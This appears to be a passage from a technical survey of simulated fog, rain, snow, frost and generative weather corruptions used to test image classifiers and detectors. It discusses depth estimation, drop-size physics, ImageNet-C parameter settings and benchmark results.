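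Most photographs have no stereo partner or 3D model. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) therefore ran MiDaS, a neural network that estimates depth from a single picture, on the ImageNet validation images. Their benchmark for classifiers, ImageNet-3DCC, includes fog that follows the scattering equation. Kirillova, Mirza and colleagues (2024) used the same network in *Into the Fog* to add fog to videos for testing software that tracks moving objects.

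MiDaS estimates only relative inverse depth, with an unknown scale and shift. Without the scale, β no longer has units of "per metre", because doubling every distance and halving β gives the same picture. The unknown shift also distorts relative distances. For example, objects at 10 m and 50 m have inverse depths of 0.10 and 0.02. If the estimates are too high by 0.01, the objects move to 9 m and 33 m, and at β = 0.02 the farther one keeps 51 per cent of its contrast instead of 37 per cent.

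Newer networks estimate depth in metres. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses one of these, Depth Pro, instead of a method that fills in missing laser measurements, because that method's depths were wrong beyond the laser's range, particularly in the sky. If the sky is placed too close to the camera, it stays clear in the simulated fog while the buildings below it vanish.

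Some tests use no measured or estimated depth. *FogGuard* (2024) describes a common substitute that treats the centre of the picture as farthest away and the edges as nearest, which suits a straight road but few other scenes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a test of drone detectors, also computes depth from a fixed rule, and notes that the result isn't physically accurate. Its β values, from 0.05 to 0.14, can't be converted to visibility in metres because the depths aren't in metres. The rule also depends on the picture's resolution. A published β is therefore uninformative unless the depth method is reported with it.

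### What depth errors do

If the estimated distance is too long by Δ metres, the transmission is too low by a factor of exp(−βΔ). A 10 m overestimate removes 18 per cent of the remaining contrast at β = 0.02 and 45 per cent at β = 0.06. Errors proportional to distance change the transmission most where βℓ = 1, at a third of the visibility, because nearer objects have little fog in front of them and much farther ones have already faded. With visibility at 150 m, a tester should check depth most carefully around 50 m.

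In *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues (2019) found that the smoothing filter in Foggy Cityscapes copied colour patterns into the fog, so a striped awning could end up with stripes of thicker and thinner fog. Their replacement filter gives weight to neighbouring pixels that belong to the same hand-labelled object or have a similar colour. This keeps the fog from bleeding across the edge between a near car and the distant building behind it, where errors are easier to see.

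To find out whether depth quality matters in practice, Sakaridis and colleagues retrained a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, on three versions of their fog and tested it on 101 real foggy photographs. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. The network scored 34.9 per cent before any training on fog. After training, it scored 36.2 when the program had filled holes in the depth map by copying the nearest known depth, 36.8 with the plane-fitting repair, and 37.8 with the smoothing filter as well. Better depth accounted for more than half of the total gain, but the training schedule mattered more, because with a constant learning rate, training on any of the three versions lowered the score below 34.9.

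Hahner and colleagues compared Foggy Synscapes with Foggy Cityscapes in the same way, using two network designs and two sets of real foggy photographs. Foggy Synscapes gave better results throughout, even when they used only 498 of its images, as many as in the hand-filtered part of Foggy Cityscapes. They credit the quality of the fog, which is plausible, but the underlying scenes also differ, so the experiment can't separate the effect of exact depth from other advantages of the rendered images. In some cases the 498 images gave better results than the full set, which they don't explain.

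Both experiments used fog for training. For testing, Kar and colleagues checked whether estimated depth gives similar results to true depth. They used 3D scans of indoor spaces to simulate fog with each kind of depth, then measured the errors of a network that predicts surface orientation. The errors under the two kinds of fog had a correlation of 0.78, so images that were hard with true depth were mostly hard with estimated depth too. However, the correlation doesn't show that the average error was the same, and rooms have a much narrower range of distances than streets.

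### Scores on flat and depth-aware fog

Flat fog has become one of the milder corruptions in ImageNet-C. The reference network, AlexNet, misclassified 43.5 per cent of clean images and 81.9 per cent of foggy ones, averaged over the five levels. Based on the relative scores that Hendrycks and Dietterich report, fog reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and AlexNet's by 38. Across all 15 corruptions, however, ResNet-50's losses were on average slightly larger than AlexNet's. A vision transformer in *Domain-Conditioned Transformer for Fully Test-time Adaptation* (2024) classified 56.5 per cent of level 5 fog images correctly, compared with an average of 51.0 per cent over all level 5 corruptions. Its accuracy was 31.8 per cent on the level 5 contrast corruption, which keeps only 5 per cent of the contrast.

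Judging by the available scores, depth-aware fog seems to be harder for classifiers than flat fog, even though the object to classify is usually in the foreground, where this fog is thinnest. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested small vision transformers that merge parts of the image to save computation. On level 5 fog in ImageNet-3DCC, ViT-S scored 31.3 per cent, about ten points below its average of 41.5 for the whole benchmark, and DeiT-S scored 38.7. The flat-fog results come from different classifiers, so the size of the gap between the two kinds of fog remains uncertain.

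ImageNet-3DCC is not harder than ImageNet-C overall, either. *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) reports that an unadapted ResNet-50 got 69 per cent of level 5 images wrong on ImageNet-3DCC and 82 per cent on ImageNet-C, though the two averages cover different sets of corruptions. For corruptions with a 2D counterpart, Kar and colleagues tuned each level to match ImageNet-C's average SSIM, so their fog levels match ImageNet-C's in measured distortion and do not represent a particular visibility.

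The choice of benchmark can change whether one training method looks better than another. Kar and colleagues compared ANT, which trains a classifier on noise designed to mislead it, with AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of each picture. ANT had the lower mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, but the two performed about equally on ImageNet-3DCC. This comparison covers all corruptions, so fog may have contributed little to it.

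*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 object detectors on flat and depth-aware corruptions at level 3. The detectors scored reasonably on most corruptions but appeared to fail completely on depth-aware fog and two kinds of depth-aware motion blur. The paper treats this as a near-total lack of generalisation. However, a fault in producing the images, or boxes that no longer line up with the objects, would also give every detector a score near zero, so it is worth checking the images before drawing conclusions about the detectors. Average scores on the flat and depth-aware corruptions were strongly correlated, so the flat set, which takes less work to produce, gives much the same overall ranking.

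Depth-aware fog allows measurements that flat fog can't provide. Sakaridis and colleagues sorted pixels by distance and found that training on fog helped most beyond 50 m. When they varied β, a network trained only on clear scenes lost accuracy rapidly as the fog thickened, whereas networks trained at one density kept their accuracy in lighter fog but lost it in denser fog. For a road camera, results like these can be used to state the visibility at which it stops being reliable, if tests in real fog confirm them.

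### What one β leaves out

Real fog is often patchy, so the average β doesn't determine how much of the scene is visible. If half the lines of sight have no fog and half have β = 0.04, the average β is 0.02, but the average transmission at 100 m is 51 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for uniform fog with the same average. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) varies β across the picture with random patterns at six sizes and keeps its average within 5 per cent of the chosen value. Such a map treats each patch as if it stretched from the camera to the scene. A real fog bank may begin 50 m away, hiding a lorry behind it but not a cyclist in front of it. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset for laser sensors, models this by placing three-dimensional plumes of fog in simulated towns and tracing light through them.

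Assuming constant airlight suits daytime fog. At night, the light in the fog comes from headlights and street lamps, and its brightness depends on where they are and which way they point. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) replaces L(1 − t) with a sum over the lamps in the scene. Each lamp's contribution depends on the angle through which its light must turn to reach the camera. Fog droplets scatter most light roughly forwards, so oncoming headlights produce more glare than a lamp behind the camera.

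The equation also treats light that leaves the line of sight as lost. In dense fog some of it scatters again and reaches the camera from a slightly different direction, which puts haloes around lamps and softens edges. *SynFog* (2024) adds that the standard model ignores light the scene reflects into the fog. It instead uses volumetric path tracing, which follows simulated rays through many scattering events. This requires a full 3D scene, so it can't be applied to existing photographs.

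*SynFog* then passes the result through a model of the camera, and finds that noise increases with fog density. Suppose a camera has a = 0.002 and b = 0.0001 in the noise model from the previous section, and a dark object has a raw value of 0.2 against a background and airlight of 0.6. In clear air, the difference of 0.4 is 11 times the noise in the background. At 100 m in fog with β = 0.02, the difference shrinks to 0.054 but the noise does not shrink, because the airlight adds shot noise, so the difference is only 1.5 times the noise. Adding fog to a finished photograph multiplies both its contrast and its noise by t, so distant objects come out faint but with too little noise. A simulator that works on raw values can add the missing noise after adding the fog.

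Simulated fog can also look wrong because of the airlight colour, L, which simulators usually estimate from a bright, distant-looking part of the picture. Under a cloudless sky, that part can be blue, and Hahner and colleagues found that the fog then looked bluish. In work by Sakaridis and colleagues, the estimate sometimes came from something other than sky. Even with the right L, sunny scenes still have sharp shadows that would not appear on a foggy day. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only overcast scenes whose airlight pixel was labelled as sky, which reduced 3,475 finely labelled pictures to 550.

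Few ImageNet photographs would pass a similar filter, because many are close-ups or indoor shots and some have a plain background with no meaningful depth. Even with correct distances, physically accurate fog may barely test the classifier. A dog 2 m from the camera keeps 96 per cent of its contrast when visibility is 150 m. Visibility would have to fall to 6.5 m to cut the dog's contrast to the 40 per cent of ImageNet-C's level 1, and to 4.3 m to match level 5. A fog score on ImageNet therefore can't be converted into a visibility on the road. That conversion requires pictures of the kind the camera will take, with distances in metres.

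## Modelling rain and snow, and why a few parameters are not enough

Rain has no single parameter that ranks its severity the way β ranks uniform daytime fogs, where a larger β means less contrast at every distance. The usual measure is the rain rate, the depth of water that would collect on flat ground in an hour, but two photographs taken at the same rain rate can look very different.

### What rain does to a picture

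Rain changes a photograph in at least seven ways, and each depends on more than how hard it is raining.

| Effect | What it depends on besides the rain rate |
|---|---|
| Streaks from nearby drops | Drop size, wind, shutter speed, aperture, focus, camera movement, surrounding light |
| Pale veil from distant drops | Distance to each object, drop size, daylight |
| Drops on the lens or windscreen | Time since the last wipe, angle and coating of the glass, focus |
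| Wet, reflecting surfaces | Materials, puddles, nearby lights, how long it has rained |
| Darker sky | Cloud, time of day, the camera's exposure control |
| Spray | Traffic, speed, road surface |
| Changed content | Umbrellas, hoods, headlights, fewer people outdoors |

Rousseau, Jolivet and Ghazanfarpour (2006), in *Realistic real-time rain rendering*, call inserting fog or snow into a scene rather straightforward, but say that rendered rain often lacks realism. One difficulty is that each drop is a small lens. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, model a drop as gathering light from a 165-degree field of view, compared with 70 to 100 degrees for a typical camera. A drop can therefore shine against a dark hedge with light from a part of the sky outside the picture, but may be invisible against a pale wall.

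Many real pictures of rain have none of the streaks that most people would draw. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) describes the rainy photographs in nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, as dark and gloomy, with out-of-focus drops on the lens and no visible falling rain.

Some effects outlast the rain. Ten minutes after a shower the rain rate is zero, but the road still reflects headlights and passing lorries still throw up spray. The number of drops on a windscreen depends on how much rain has hit it since the wiper last passed, so it can change sharply within a second while the rain rate stays the same.

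A corruption changes only the quality of an image, so a program that changes what is in the scene is not applying one, even if the correct label stays the same. Sometimes the label changes too. ImageNet has a class for umbrellas, so adding an umbrella to a picture of a dog gives the picture a second correct label.

### From rain rate to raindrops

To draw falling rain, a simulator needs to know how many drops of each size are in the air. Most use a formula from Marshall and Palmer (1948), in *The Distribution of Raindrops with Size*, who caught rain on dyed filter paper in Ottawa in the summer of 1946 and measured the marks. In the units that *Notes on the Marshall-Palmer distribution and the Z-RR relation* gives, the formula is

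N(D) = 8,000·exp(−ΛD), with Λ = 4.1·R^(−0.21).

Here D is the drop diameter in millimetres, R is the rain rate in mm/h, and N(D) is the number of drops per cubic metre of air for each millimetre of diameter. Heavier rain has a smaller Λ, so the number of drops falls more slowly as diameter increases. Integrating N(D) from D₀ upwards gives the number of drops per cubic metre larger than D₀ as (8,000/Λ)·exp(−ΛD₀).

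| Rain rate, mm/h | Λ, per mm | All drops per m³ | Drops over 2 mm per m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.10 | 1,950 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.53 | 3,160 | 20 |
| 50 | 1.80 | 4,440 | 121 |
| 100 | 1.56 | 5,130 | 227 |
| 200 | 1.35 | 5,940 | 400 |

When the rainfall rate increases from 10 to 100 mm/h, the total number of drops rises by only 60 per cent, while the number over 2 mm rises elevenfold. Heavy rain therefore looks different mainly because it has more large drops. The totals in the table are too high, since Marshall and Palmer found fewer drops below about 1.5 mm than their formula predicts. Their Ottawa curves stop at 23 mm/h, so a simulator that uses the formula at 200 mm/h is far outside the range of those curves.

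The formula is an average over many rainfalls, and a particular shower can differ from it a lot. The rain rate is the number of drops in each cubic metre times their volume and speed, added up over all drop sizes. A 1 mm drop falls at about 4 m/s and a 3 mm drop at about 8 m/s, so a rate of 10 mm/h could come from roughly 1,300 drops of 1 mm in each cubic metre, or from 25 drops of 3 mm. The smaller drops would give a fine haze and the larger ones a few bold streaks.

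Real rain contains drops of different sizes, and the mix varies. Tall shower clouds tend to produce larger drops than flat layers of winter cloud, and a storm with both kinds of cloud can have two common drop sizes. This variation also makes it harder to measure rain by radar. Northern Vermont University's *Rainfall Estimation* explains that the strength of the echo depends on both the rain rate and the drop sizes, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Meteorologists solve it by assuming that drop sizes follow the Marshall-Palmer distribution. A rain simulator that takes only a rate in mm/h makes the same assumption.

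### The same rain at two shutter speeds

A falling drop leaves a streak as long as the distance it travels while the shutter is open. A 2 mm drop falls at about 6.5 m/s, so its streak is 65 mm long at an exposure of 1/100 s and 6.5 mm at 1/1000 s. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the drop is 2 m away, the streak is one pixel wide and 32 pixels long at the longer exposure, or 3 pixels long at the shorter one.

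In the same rain, a longer exposure makes the streaks fainter as well as longer. The drop takes 2 mm ÷ 6.5 m/s, or 0.31 milliseconds, to pass any one point. That is 3 per cent of a 1/100 s exposure and 31 per cent of a 1/1000 s exposure, and the pixel records the background for the rest of the time. If the drop is brighter than the background by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raises the pixel by only 0.015 at 1/100 s, which could easily disappear in the sensor noise, and by 0.15 at 1/1000 s.

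Garg and Nayar (2005), in *When Does a Camera See Rain?*, analysed how the visibility of rain depends on camera settings and suggested choosing settings that reduce it. In measurements published by Columbia University, visibility fell to about a quarter as the exposure time T rose from 8 to 125 milliseconds, in proportion to 1/√T. The square root arises because more than one drop can cross a pixel during an exposure. Each drop's contribution to the pixel's brightness shrinks as 1/T, but the number of drops grows with T, and a random count varies by the square root of its mean. The variation in brightness is therefore proportional to √T/T, or 1/√T.

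The visibility of rain also depends on the camera's aperture and focus. In the same measurements, rain was most visible with the camera focused near the hyperfocal distance, which keeps the widest range of distances sharp. A wide aperture spreads a nearby drop over so many pixels that it fades from view.

Drops of the same size can also fall at different speeds. Tables give fall speeds in still air, where the largest drops reach about 10 m/s, according to NASA's *How fast do raindrops fall?*. Bringi, Thurai and Baumgardner (2018), in *Raindrop fall velocities from an optical array probe and 2-D video disdrometer*, found average speeds 25 to 30 per cent lower in strong turbulence, which would shorten the 65 mm streak to between 46 and 49 mm. Driving has a larger effect. Relative to a camera pointing out of the side window of a car at 50 km/h, the same drop moves at about 15 m/s, so its streak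 at 1/100 s is about 150 mm long and slants 65 degrees from the vertical.

Raindrops wobble as they fall, and Garg and Nayar (2006) explain in *Photorealistic rendering of rain streaks* that the wobble produces complicated patterns of light within a single streak.

### Why one number cannot order rain

Sensor noise at a pixel depends on that pixel's value, and the effect of uniform fog depends on that value and the distance to the surface shown there. The effect of rain also depends on what the surfaces are made of, the light outside the frame, the camera's settings and the weather over the past hour. A corruption function c(x; θ, seed) doesn't receive this information with the image, so it has to use assumed values or leave these factors out.

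There are also too many combinations to test. Five settings for each of ten variables would make nearly ten million test sets. Testing one variable at a time would miss the interactions between them. For example, a wet road changes the picture most when it has a bright light to reflect, and shutter speed affects streaks only if drops are close enough to leave them.

A severity scale also has to rank conditions from weak to strong. One rain is clearly stronger than another if it produces more of every effect. But a shower that has just started adds streaks to the image while the road is still dry, and one that has just ended leaves a shiny road and no streaks, so neither produces more of every effect. To rank them, the tester has to decide how much reflection is as severe as a given number of streaks, and the answer depends on the system under test.

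Rain can still be simulated, and even a short function can test whether a classifier handles streaks. The image library imgaug, for example, offers Rain and RainLayer alongside its fog and snowflake functions. But the levels of such a function describe the streaks, so a score at level 3 doesn't correspond to any particular weather.

### Renderers that use rain rate as a dial

The best objection to this argument is that physics-based renderers already generate rain from a single number. Halder and colleagues built one that adds rain to street photographs at any chosen rate. It works as follows:

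1. Estimate the distance to the object at every pixel.
2. Add the veil from distant drops, using the fog equation with an attenuation that depends on the rain rate.
3. Simulate the position and path of every drop at least 1 mm across, taking account of the camera's lens, exposure and speed.
4. For each drop large enough to see, pick the closest match from a library of 20 streaks, each with 10 patterns of wobble, and stretch it to fit the drop's path.
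5. Set the streak's brightness to 94 per cent of the average light in the drop's field of view plus 6 per cent of the average light all round, with the unseen surroundings guessed from the photograph.
6. Blur the streak according to its distance from the plane of focus, and blend it in according to the share of the exposure for which the drop covers each pixel.
7. Rescale the picture to its original average brightness.

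The veil's transmission is exp(−0.312·R^0.67·d). The paper doesn't give the unit of the distance d, but it must be kilometres, because if d were in metres, even light rain would hide everything beyond a few metres. Visibility is then about 700 m at 50 mm/h and 280 m at 200 mm/h, so even a violent storm hides less than the fog with 150 m visibility in the previous section. Most drops contribute only to this veil, since at 50 mm/h only 1.24 per cent cover a pixel or more.

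Halder and colleagues tested six object detectors on 7,480 pictures from KITTI, a driving dataset, and six segmentation networks on 2,995 pictures from Cityscapes. They used seven rain rates from 1 to 200 mm/h. They describe about 10 mm/h as moderate rain and anything above 50 mm/h as heavy, and say that outside the tropics 200 mm/h usually lasts only a few minutes.

The reported typical loss was about 15 per cent of the clear-weather score for detectors and 60 per cent for segmentation. In rain of 200 mm/h, every detector lost at least 12 per cent and three lost 25 to 30 per cent. The segmentation network ESPNet was among the best three in clear weather but lost 85 per cent and came last at 200 mm/h. The choice of rain rate can therefore change which network scores best.

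Detectors' scores fell roughly in a straight line as simulated fog thickened, but rain affected them more erratically, in a way Halder and colleagues call "chaotic". A streak may or may not cross the part of a pedestrian that the detector relies on. Repeating the test at each rain rate with several random seeds would show how much of this variation is chance.

Rainfall rate alone can set the severity because Halder and colleagues held the other variables fixed or took them from the dataset. They used an exposure of 2 milliseconds for KITTI and 5 for Cityscapes, so a 2 mm drop falling past a stationary camera leaves a 13 mm streak in KITTI and a 33 mm streak in Cityscapes. The same rate, such as 50 mm/h, therefore produces a different corruption in each dataset. The last step of the method also assumes that the camera corrects for the darker sky. A real camera might do this with a longer exposure,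 which would lengthen and fade the streaks, but the renderer keeps the exposure the same.

The renderer doesn't simulate wet surfaces or splashes, which Halder and colleagues say would require more information about the lighting and about the position and material of every surface. It also leaves out drops on the lens, the most obvious sign of rain in the nuScenes photographs.

Tremblay and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the first study, tried to add some of what was missing. They first repeated the tests at 5, 25, 50, 100 and 200 mm/h. They also tested two networks that estimate depth, and the error at 200 mm/h was three times as large as in clear weather. Then they used CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to make clear photographs look rainy, to add a wet look before drawing the streaks.

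Adding the wet look made the networks perform much worse at the same rain rate. The detector YOLOv2 scored 34.6 per cent in clear weather and 20.4 per cent at 200 mm/h with only streaks and a veil. With the wet look added, it scored 7.5 per cent at only 100 mm/h. For one of the depth networks, the wet look made the error 80 to 100 per cent larger at the same rain rate. Some of this extra drop in performance probably comes from CycleGAN's mistakes, since it blurs the whole picture and sometimes puts reflections where nothing could cause them. Still, the results show that rain rate alone doesn't determine how hard a test is, even with the same scenes and the same simulated drops.

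Ranking rain from weak to strong is also difficult because its effect depends on the network. For YOLOv2, the wet look without any streaks did about as much damage as physical rain at 100 mm/h. For the depth network, the wet look alone did little damage, while physical rain raised the error steadily with the rate. A scale that put the wet look and 100 mm/h rain at the same level would therefore fit YOLOv2 but not the depth network.

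Real rain lowered YOLOv2's score more than the physical simulation alone did. On real photographs, the score fell from 32.5 per cent in clear weather to 16.3 per cent in rain. (The paper also gives 24.7 and 11.1 for what appears to be the same comparison, but the score roughly halves either way.) The simulation lowered the score by only 41 per cent at 200 mm/h, although it filled the air with drops and the real photographs showed none falling. The clear and rainy photographs come from different scenes, so the rain may not account for the whole difference. But lens drops, wetness and poor light, which the physical renderer leaves out, probably cause much of the loss.

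Nobody can yet check the simulated rain rate directly against photographs, because the actual rate at the moment a photograph was taken is usually unknown. Weather stations report hourly averages, as Halder and colleagues point out, but a shower can change within minutes.

Slow rendering is another obstacle. Tremblay and colleagues needed about 125 seconds on a single processor core to add 100 mm/h of rain to one Cityscapes picture. At that speed, processing the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at one rain level would take more than 70 days, though ImageNet's smaller pictures and the use of many cores would shorten this.

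It makes more sense for a test to treat rain as several corruptions than as one. The veil can have a scale in β, the streaks can have one defined for a single stated drop size and exposure, and the lens drops can have one based on the share of the picture they cover. If the score on one of these falls sharply, the tester knows which effect caused it. The tester can then combine effects to match where the camera will be used. A test for a camera behind a windscreen needs drops on the glass and a wet road, while a test for one under a deep hood may need only the wet road and the veil.

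### The ImageNet-C snow function

Falling snow is easier to draw than rain because flakes are white and don't act as lenses. ImageNet-C nevertheless uses seven parameters for it. In YAMLE's adapted copy of the code, the function works like this:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel from a normal distribution with a given mean and spread.
2. Enlarge the middle of this layer by the zoom factor, which turns single dots into larger flakes.
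3. Set every value below the threshold to 0, so that only the brightest dots remain.
4. Smear the layer in a random direction. The blur radius and blur spread determine the length of the smear.
5. Whiten the photograph. The function keeps a share k of each pixel x and takes the rest from a pale version, the larger of x and 1.5g + 0.5, where g is the pixel's grey value.
6. Add the snow layer to the whitened photograph, then add it again rotated by 180 degrees, and clip the result.

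The table shows the settings for images of standard ImageNet size. The last column gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) that Becker and colleagues measured on photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset. PSNR expresses pixel error in decibels, and a lower value means more damage.

| Level | Mean | Spread | Zoom | Threshold | Blur radius | Blur spread | Share kept, k | PSNR, dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
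| 1 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 10 | 4 | 0.80 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 12 | 4 | 0.70 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0.90 | 12 | 8 | 0.70 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 12 | 8 | 0.65 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 12 | 12 | 0.55 | 8.5 |

None of the seven parameters moves in one direction at every step. The spread never changes, and the blur radius changes only once. The zoom falls, rises twice and falls again, so flakes start out larger at level 1 than at level 5. The threshold jumps at level 3 and then drops slightly.

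The mean and the threshold also have opposite effects on the number of flakes. Before the zoom, the share of random values above the threshold is 9 per cent at level 1, 16 at level 2, 12 at level 3, and 16 at levels 4 and 5. Level 3 therefore has fewer flakes than level 2, although they are larger and brighter. The PSNR drops by 4 decibels between levels 1 and 2 but barely changes between levels 2 and 3, from 11.3 to 11.2.

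Whitening probably causes much of the measured damage. For a grey pixel, step 5 adds (1 − k)(0.5g + 0.5), so a mid-grey value of 0.5 rises by 0.15 at level 1, 0.225 at levels 2 and 3, and 0.34 at level 5. The PSNR values at the same levels convert to root-mean-square errors of 0.17, about 0.27 and 0.38, which are only a little larger. At level 5, whitening alone turns every grey above 0.63 pure white. It affects the whole photograph, even in indoor scenes, and puts no snow on the ground.

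But a large pixel error needn't mean a large effect on the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that ResNet-50 made 57 per cent as many errors as AlexNet on brightened images, 78 per cent on snow and 80 per cent on Gaussian noise. If whitening were the main problem for these networks, the snow figure should be closer to the brightness figure. Running the function once without flakes and once without whitening would show which of the two affects a given classifier more.

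Different copies of the function also draw different snow. The original blurs the flakes with an image-processing library that treats −90 degrees as vertical, so the streaks fall within 45 degrees of vertical. YAMLE replaces that library with its own blur, which rotates a vertical line by the same angles, so its streaks fall within 45 degrees of horizontal. Another adaptation, on the code-sharing site Hugging Face, skips the zoom, so its flakes all start as single pixels. Scores from these versions shouldn't be compared directly, even when they are all labelled "snow, level 3".

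### Spatter and frost

Spatter, the extra corruption that simulates blobs on a lens, starts in much the same way, by drawing random values, smoothing them and keeping those above a threshold. As the level rises from 1 to 4, the smoothing radius falls from 4 pixels to 1, so the blobs become smaller but more numerous. At the three water levels, the blobs cover roughly 3, 14 and 24 per cent of the picture. Level 1 is barely noticeable. With a PSNR of 38.7 decibels, it is the mildest setting that Becker and colleagues list for any corruption in this family.

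The function only adds the water's tint to the photograph, whereas a real drop on the lens bends the light and distorts the view of the scene. At level 4 the function switches from water to mud, which hides the picture almost completely wherever a blob is solid enough. If accuracy drops between levels 3 and 4, the tester can't tell whether the amount of dirt or the change of material caused it.

The frost function uses photographs of ice instead of modelling it. It picks a photograph of ice crystals, cuts out a random piece F the size of the image x, and returns p·x + q·F. The weights (p, q) are (1, 0.4) at level 1, (0.8, 0.6) at level 2, (0.7, 0.7) at level 3, (0.65, 0.7) at level 4 and (0.6, 0.75) at level 5. These two parameters are enough because the photograph supplies the details that would be hard to calculate, such as how the crystals branch and catch the light.

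Even this simple scale is out of order at one point, where level 4 is milder than level 3 by PSNR (10.3 decibels against 9.7). Both levels add the same amount of ice, but level 4 keeps less of the original photograph, so the weights on the photograph and the ice add up to 1.35 instead of 1.4. The picture therefore brightens less, and its pixel values stay closer to the original. By LPIPS, which compares images using neural-network features, the damage does increase at every level.

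This method limits the variety of frost. YAMLE's copy lists six ice photographs, but its random choice covers only the first five, so all the frost in a test set of 50,000 images comes from five pictures. The weights p and q can make the ice fainter or stronger but can't produce kinds of frost missing from those pictures. YAMLE's copy also stops with an error on images larger than 64 pixels, because the step that resizes the ice handles only small images.

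## Using generative models where no formula exists

ImageNet-C's frost function pastes in photographs of ice instead of calculating how crystals grow. A generative model goes much further by learning from example pictures how a whole scene changes in bad weather, so it can reproduce wet roads, dull skies and other effects that no short formula covers. The trained model is a function G(x, δ) that takes a clear picture x and a short list of numbers δ and returns a version of the scene in, say, snow.

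G is used like a hand-written corruption function, with δ replacing the parameters and the seed. But a hand-written function controls severity and randomness separately, while δ usually mixes them. Changing one number in δ might add snow, move the flakes or tint the sky, and the tester can find out which only by looking at the results.

### Learning from unpaired pictures

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, call such functions "models of natural variation". To train one for snow, they need two collections of unlabelled pictures, A in clear weather and B in snow. No picture in A needs a partner in B, so nobody has to photograph the same street twice. Training looks for a G such that

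if x ∼ P_A and δ ∼ P_Δ, then G(x, δ) ∼ P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the distributions of pictures in the two collections and P_Δ is a simple distribution for δ, such as a uniform one. In words, clear pictures that pass through G with random values of δ should, as a group, look like the snowy ones. Robey and colleagues use an existing network called MUNIT, which works roughly like this:

1. An encoder splits each picture into a content code, which should hold the objects and layout, and a short code for conditions such as the weather.
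2. A decoder rebuilds the picture from the two codes, and training penalises any difference from the original.
3. To add snow, the program keeps the content code of a clear picture, replaces the weather code with a random δ, and decodes the pair as a picture from B.
4. A second network tries to tell these pictures from real members of B, and training adjusts G until it fails.

For small images δ has two numbers, and for ImageNet pictures it has eight, each between −1 and 1.

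The matching condition applies to groups of pictures, so it can't guarantee that any one picture keeps its label. Suppose stop signs and speed-limit signs are equally common. A generator that turned every stop sign into a snowy speed-limit sign, and every speed-limit sign into a snowy stop sign, would satisfy the condition. The content code makes such swaps less likely but doesn't rule them out. G also learns any other difference between the collections. If night scenes are more common in the snowy collection, G will darken pictures as well as add snow.

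Robey and colleagues used G to make training images for classifiers and tried three ways of choosing δ: drawing several values at random and training on all the resulting images, drawing several at random and keeping only those that gave the highest loss, and following the gradient of the loss to search for harmful values. The two random methods generally worked better than the gradient search.

One experiment used CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign pictures with weather at levels from 0 (none) to 5. The generative model, G, learned from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier trained on labelled clear pictures and G's altered versions of them. At level 5, the classifier recognised 70.7 per cent of signs in snow, 70.1 per cent in haze and 74.8 per cent in rain. A classifier with ordinary training on labelled pictures from levels 0 and 2 recognised 60.9, 47.5 and 66.9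 per cent.

In another experiment, G learned ImageNet-C corruptions from ten object classes, and a ResNet-50 was then trained and tested on fifty other classes. The table gives its percentage accuracy and that of AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of an image.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | AugMix | Training with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9 | 1.1 | 31.1 |
| Frost | 16.3 | 29.5 | 36.0 |
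| Fog | 8.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Brightness | 26.9 | 0.6 | 53.0 |
| Contrast | 41.1 | 0.7 | 50.0 |

AugMix did better than G on fog. Its scores of around 1 per cent are below the 2 per cent expected from guessing among fifty classes, so something probably went wrong with those runs. Comparing G with ordinary training is more reliable, and G did better every time.

However, the weather in both experiments came from software. ImageNet-C's snow and fog are hand-written functions, and CURE-TSR shows the same photograph at every level of snow, which a real snowfall could hardly provide. The results show that the generator G can copy an existing simulator from examples well enough to make useful training images. They don't show how well G would learn from photographs of real snow, although learning from such photographs is the reason to use a generator.

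### Learning from pairs

If each clear picture has a partner that shows the same scene after the change, a generator can learn the change directly. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, do this with a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder sees a clean picture x and its altered partner x̃ and compresses the change into a code z. A decoder g then has to rebuild x̃ from x and z. A penalty keeps the codes close to a bell curve that depends only on x, so that after training a tester can draw new codes without having x̃. With the codes scaled to a standard bell curve, the learned set of altered pictures is

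S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

which means everything the decoder can make from codes no longer than ε. Wong and Kolter state two properties that such a set should have:

- **Necessary subset:** S(x) contains a picture within a small distance of the real altered picture x̃.
- **Sufficient likelihood:** a random draw from the set gives x̃ at least some minimum probability.

Wong and Kolter prove that a well-enough trained autoencoder of this kind has both properties. But neither property limits what else the set may contain, and even a set of all possible pictures would have the first. They choose ε large enough to cover every example in a validation set, because in work on adversarial attacks a set that is too large is usually better than one that is too small. A corruption test needs more caution, since any picture in S(x) that doesn't resemble weather adds errors unrelated to weather. In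 their set of lighting changes, a search for harmful codes at the full radius began to produce dark shadows that hid the objects.

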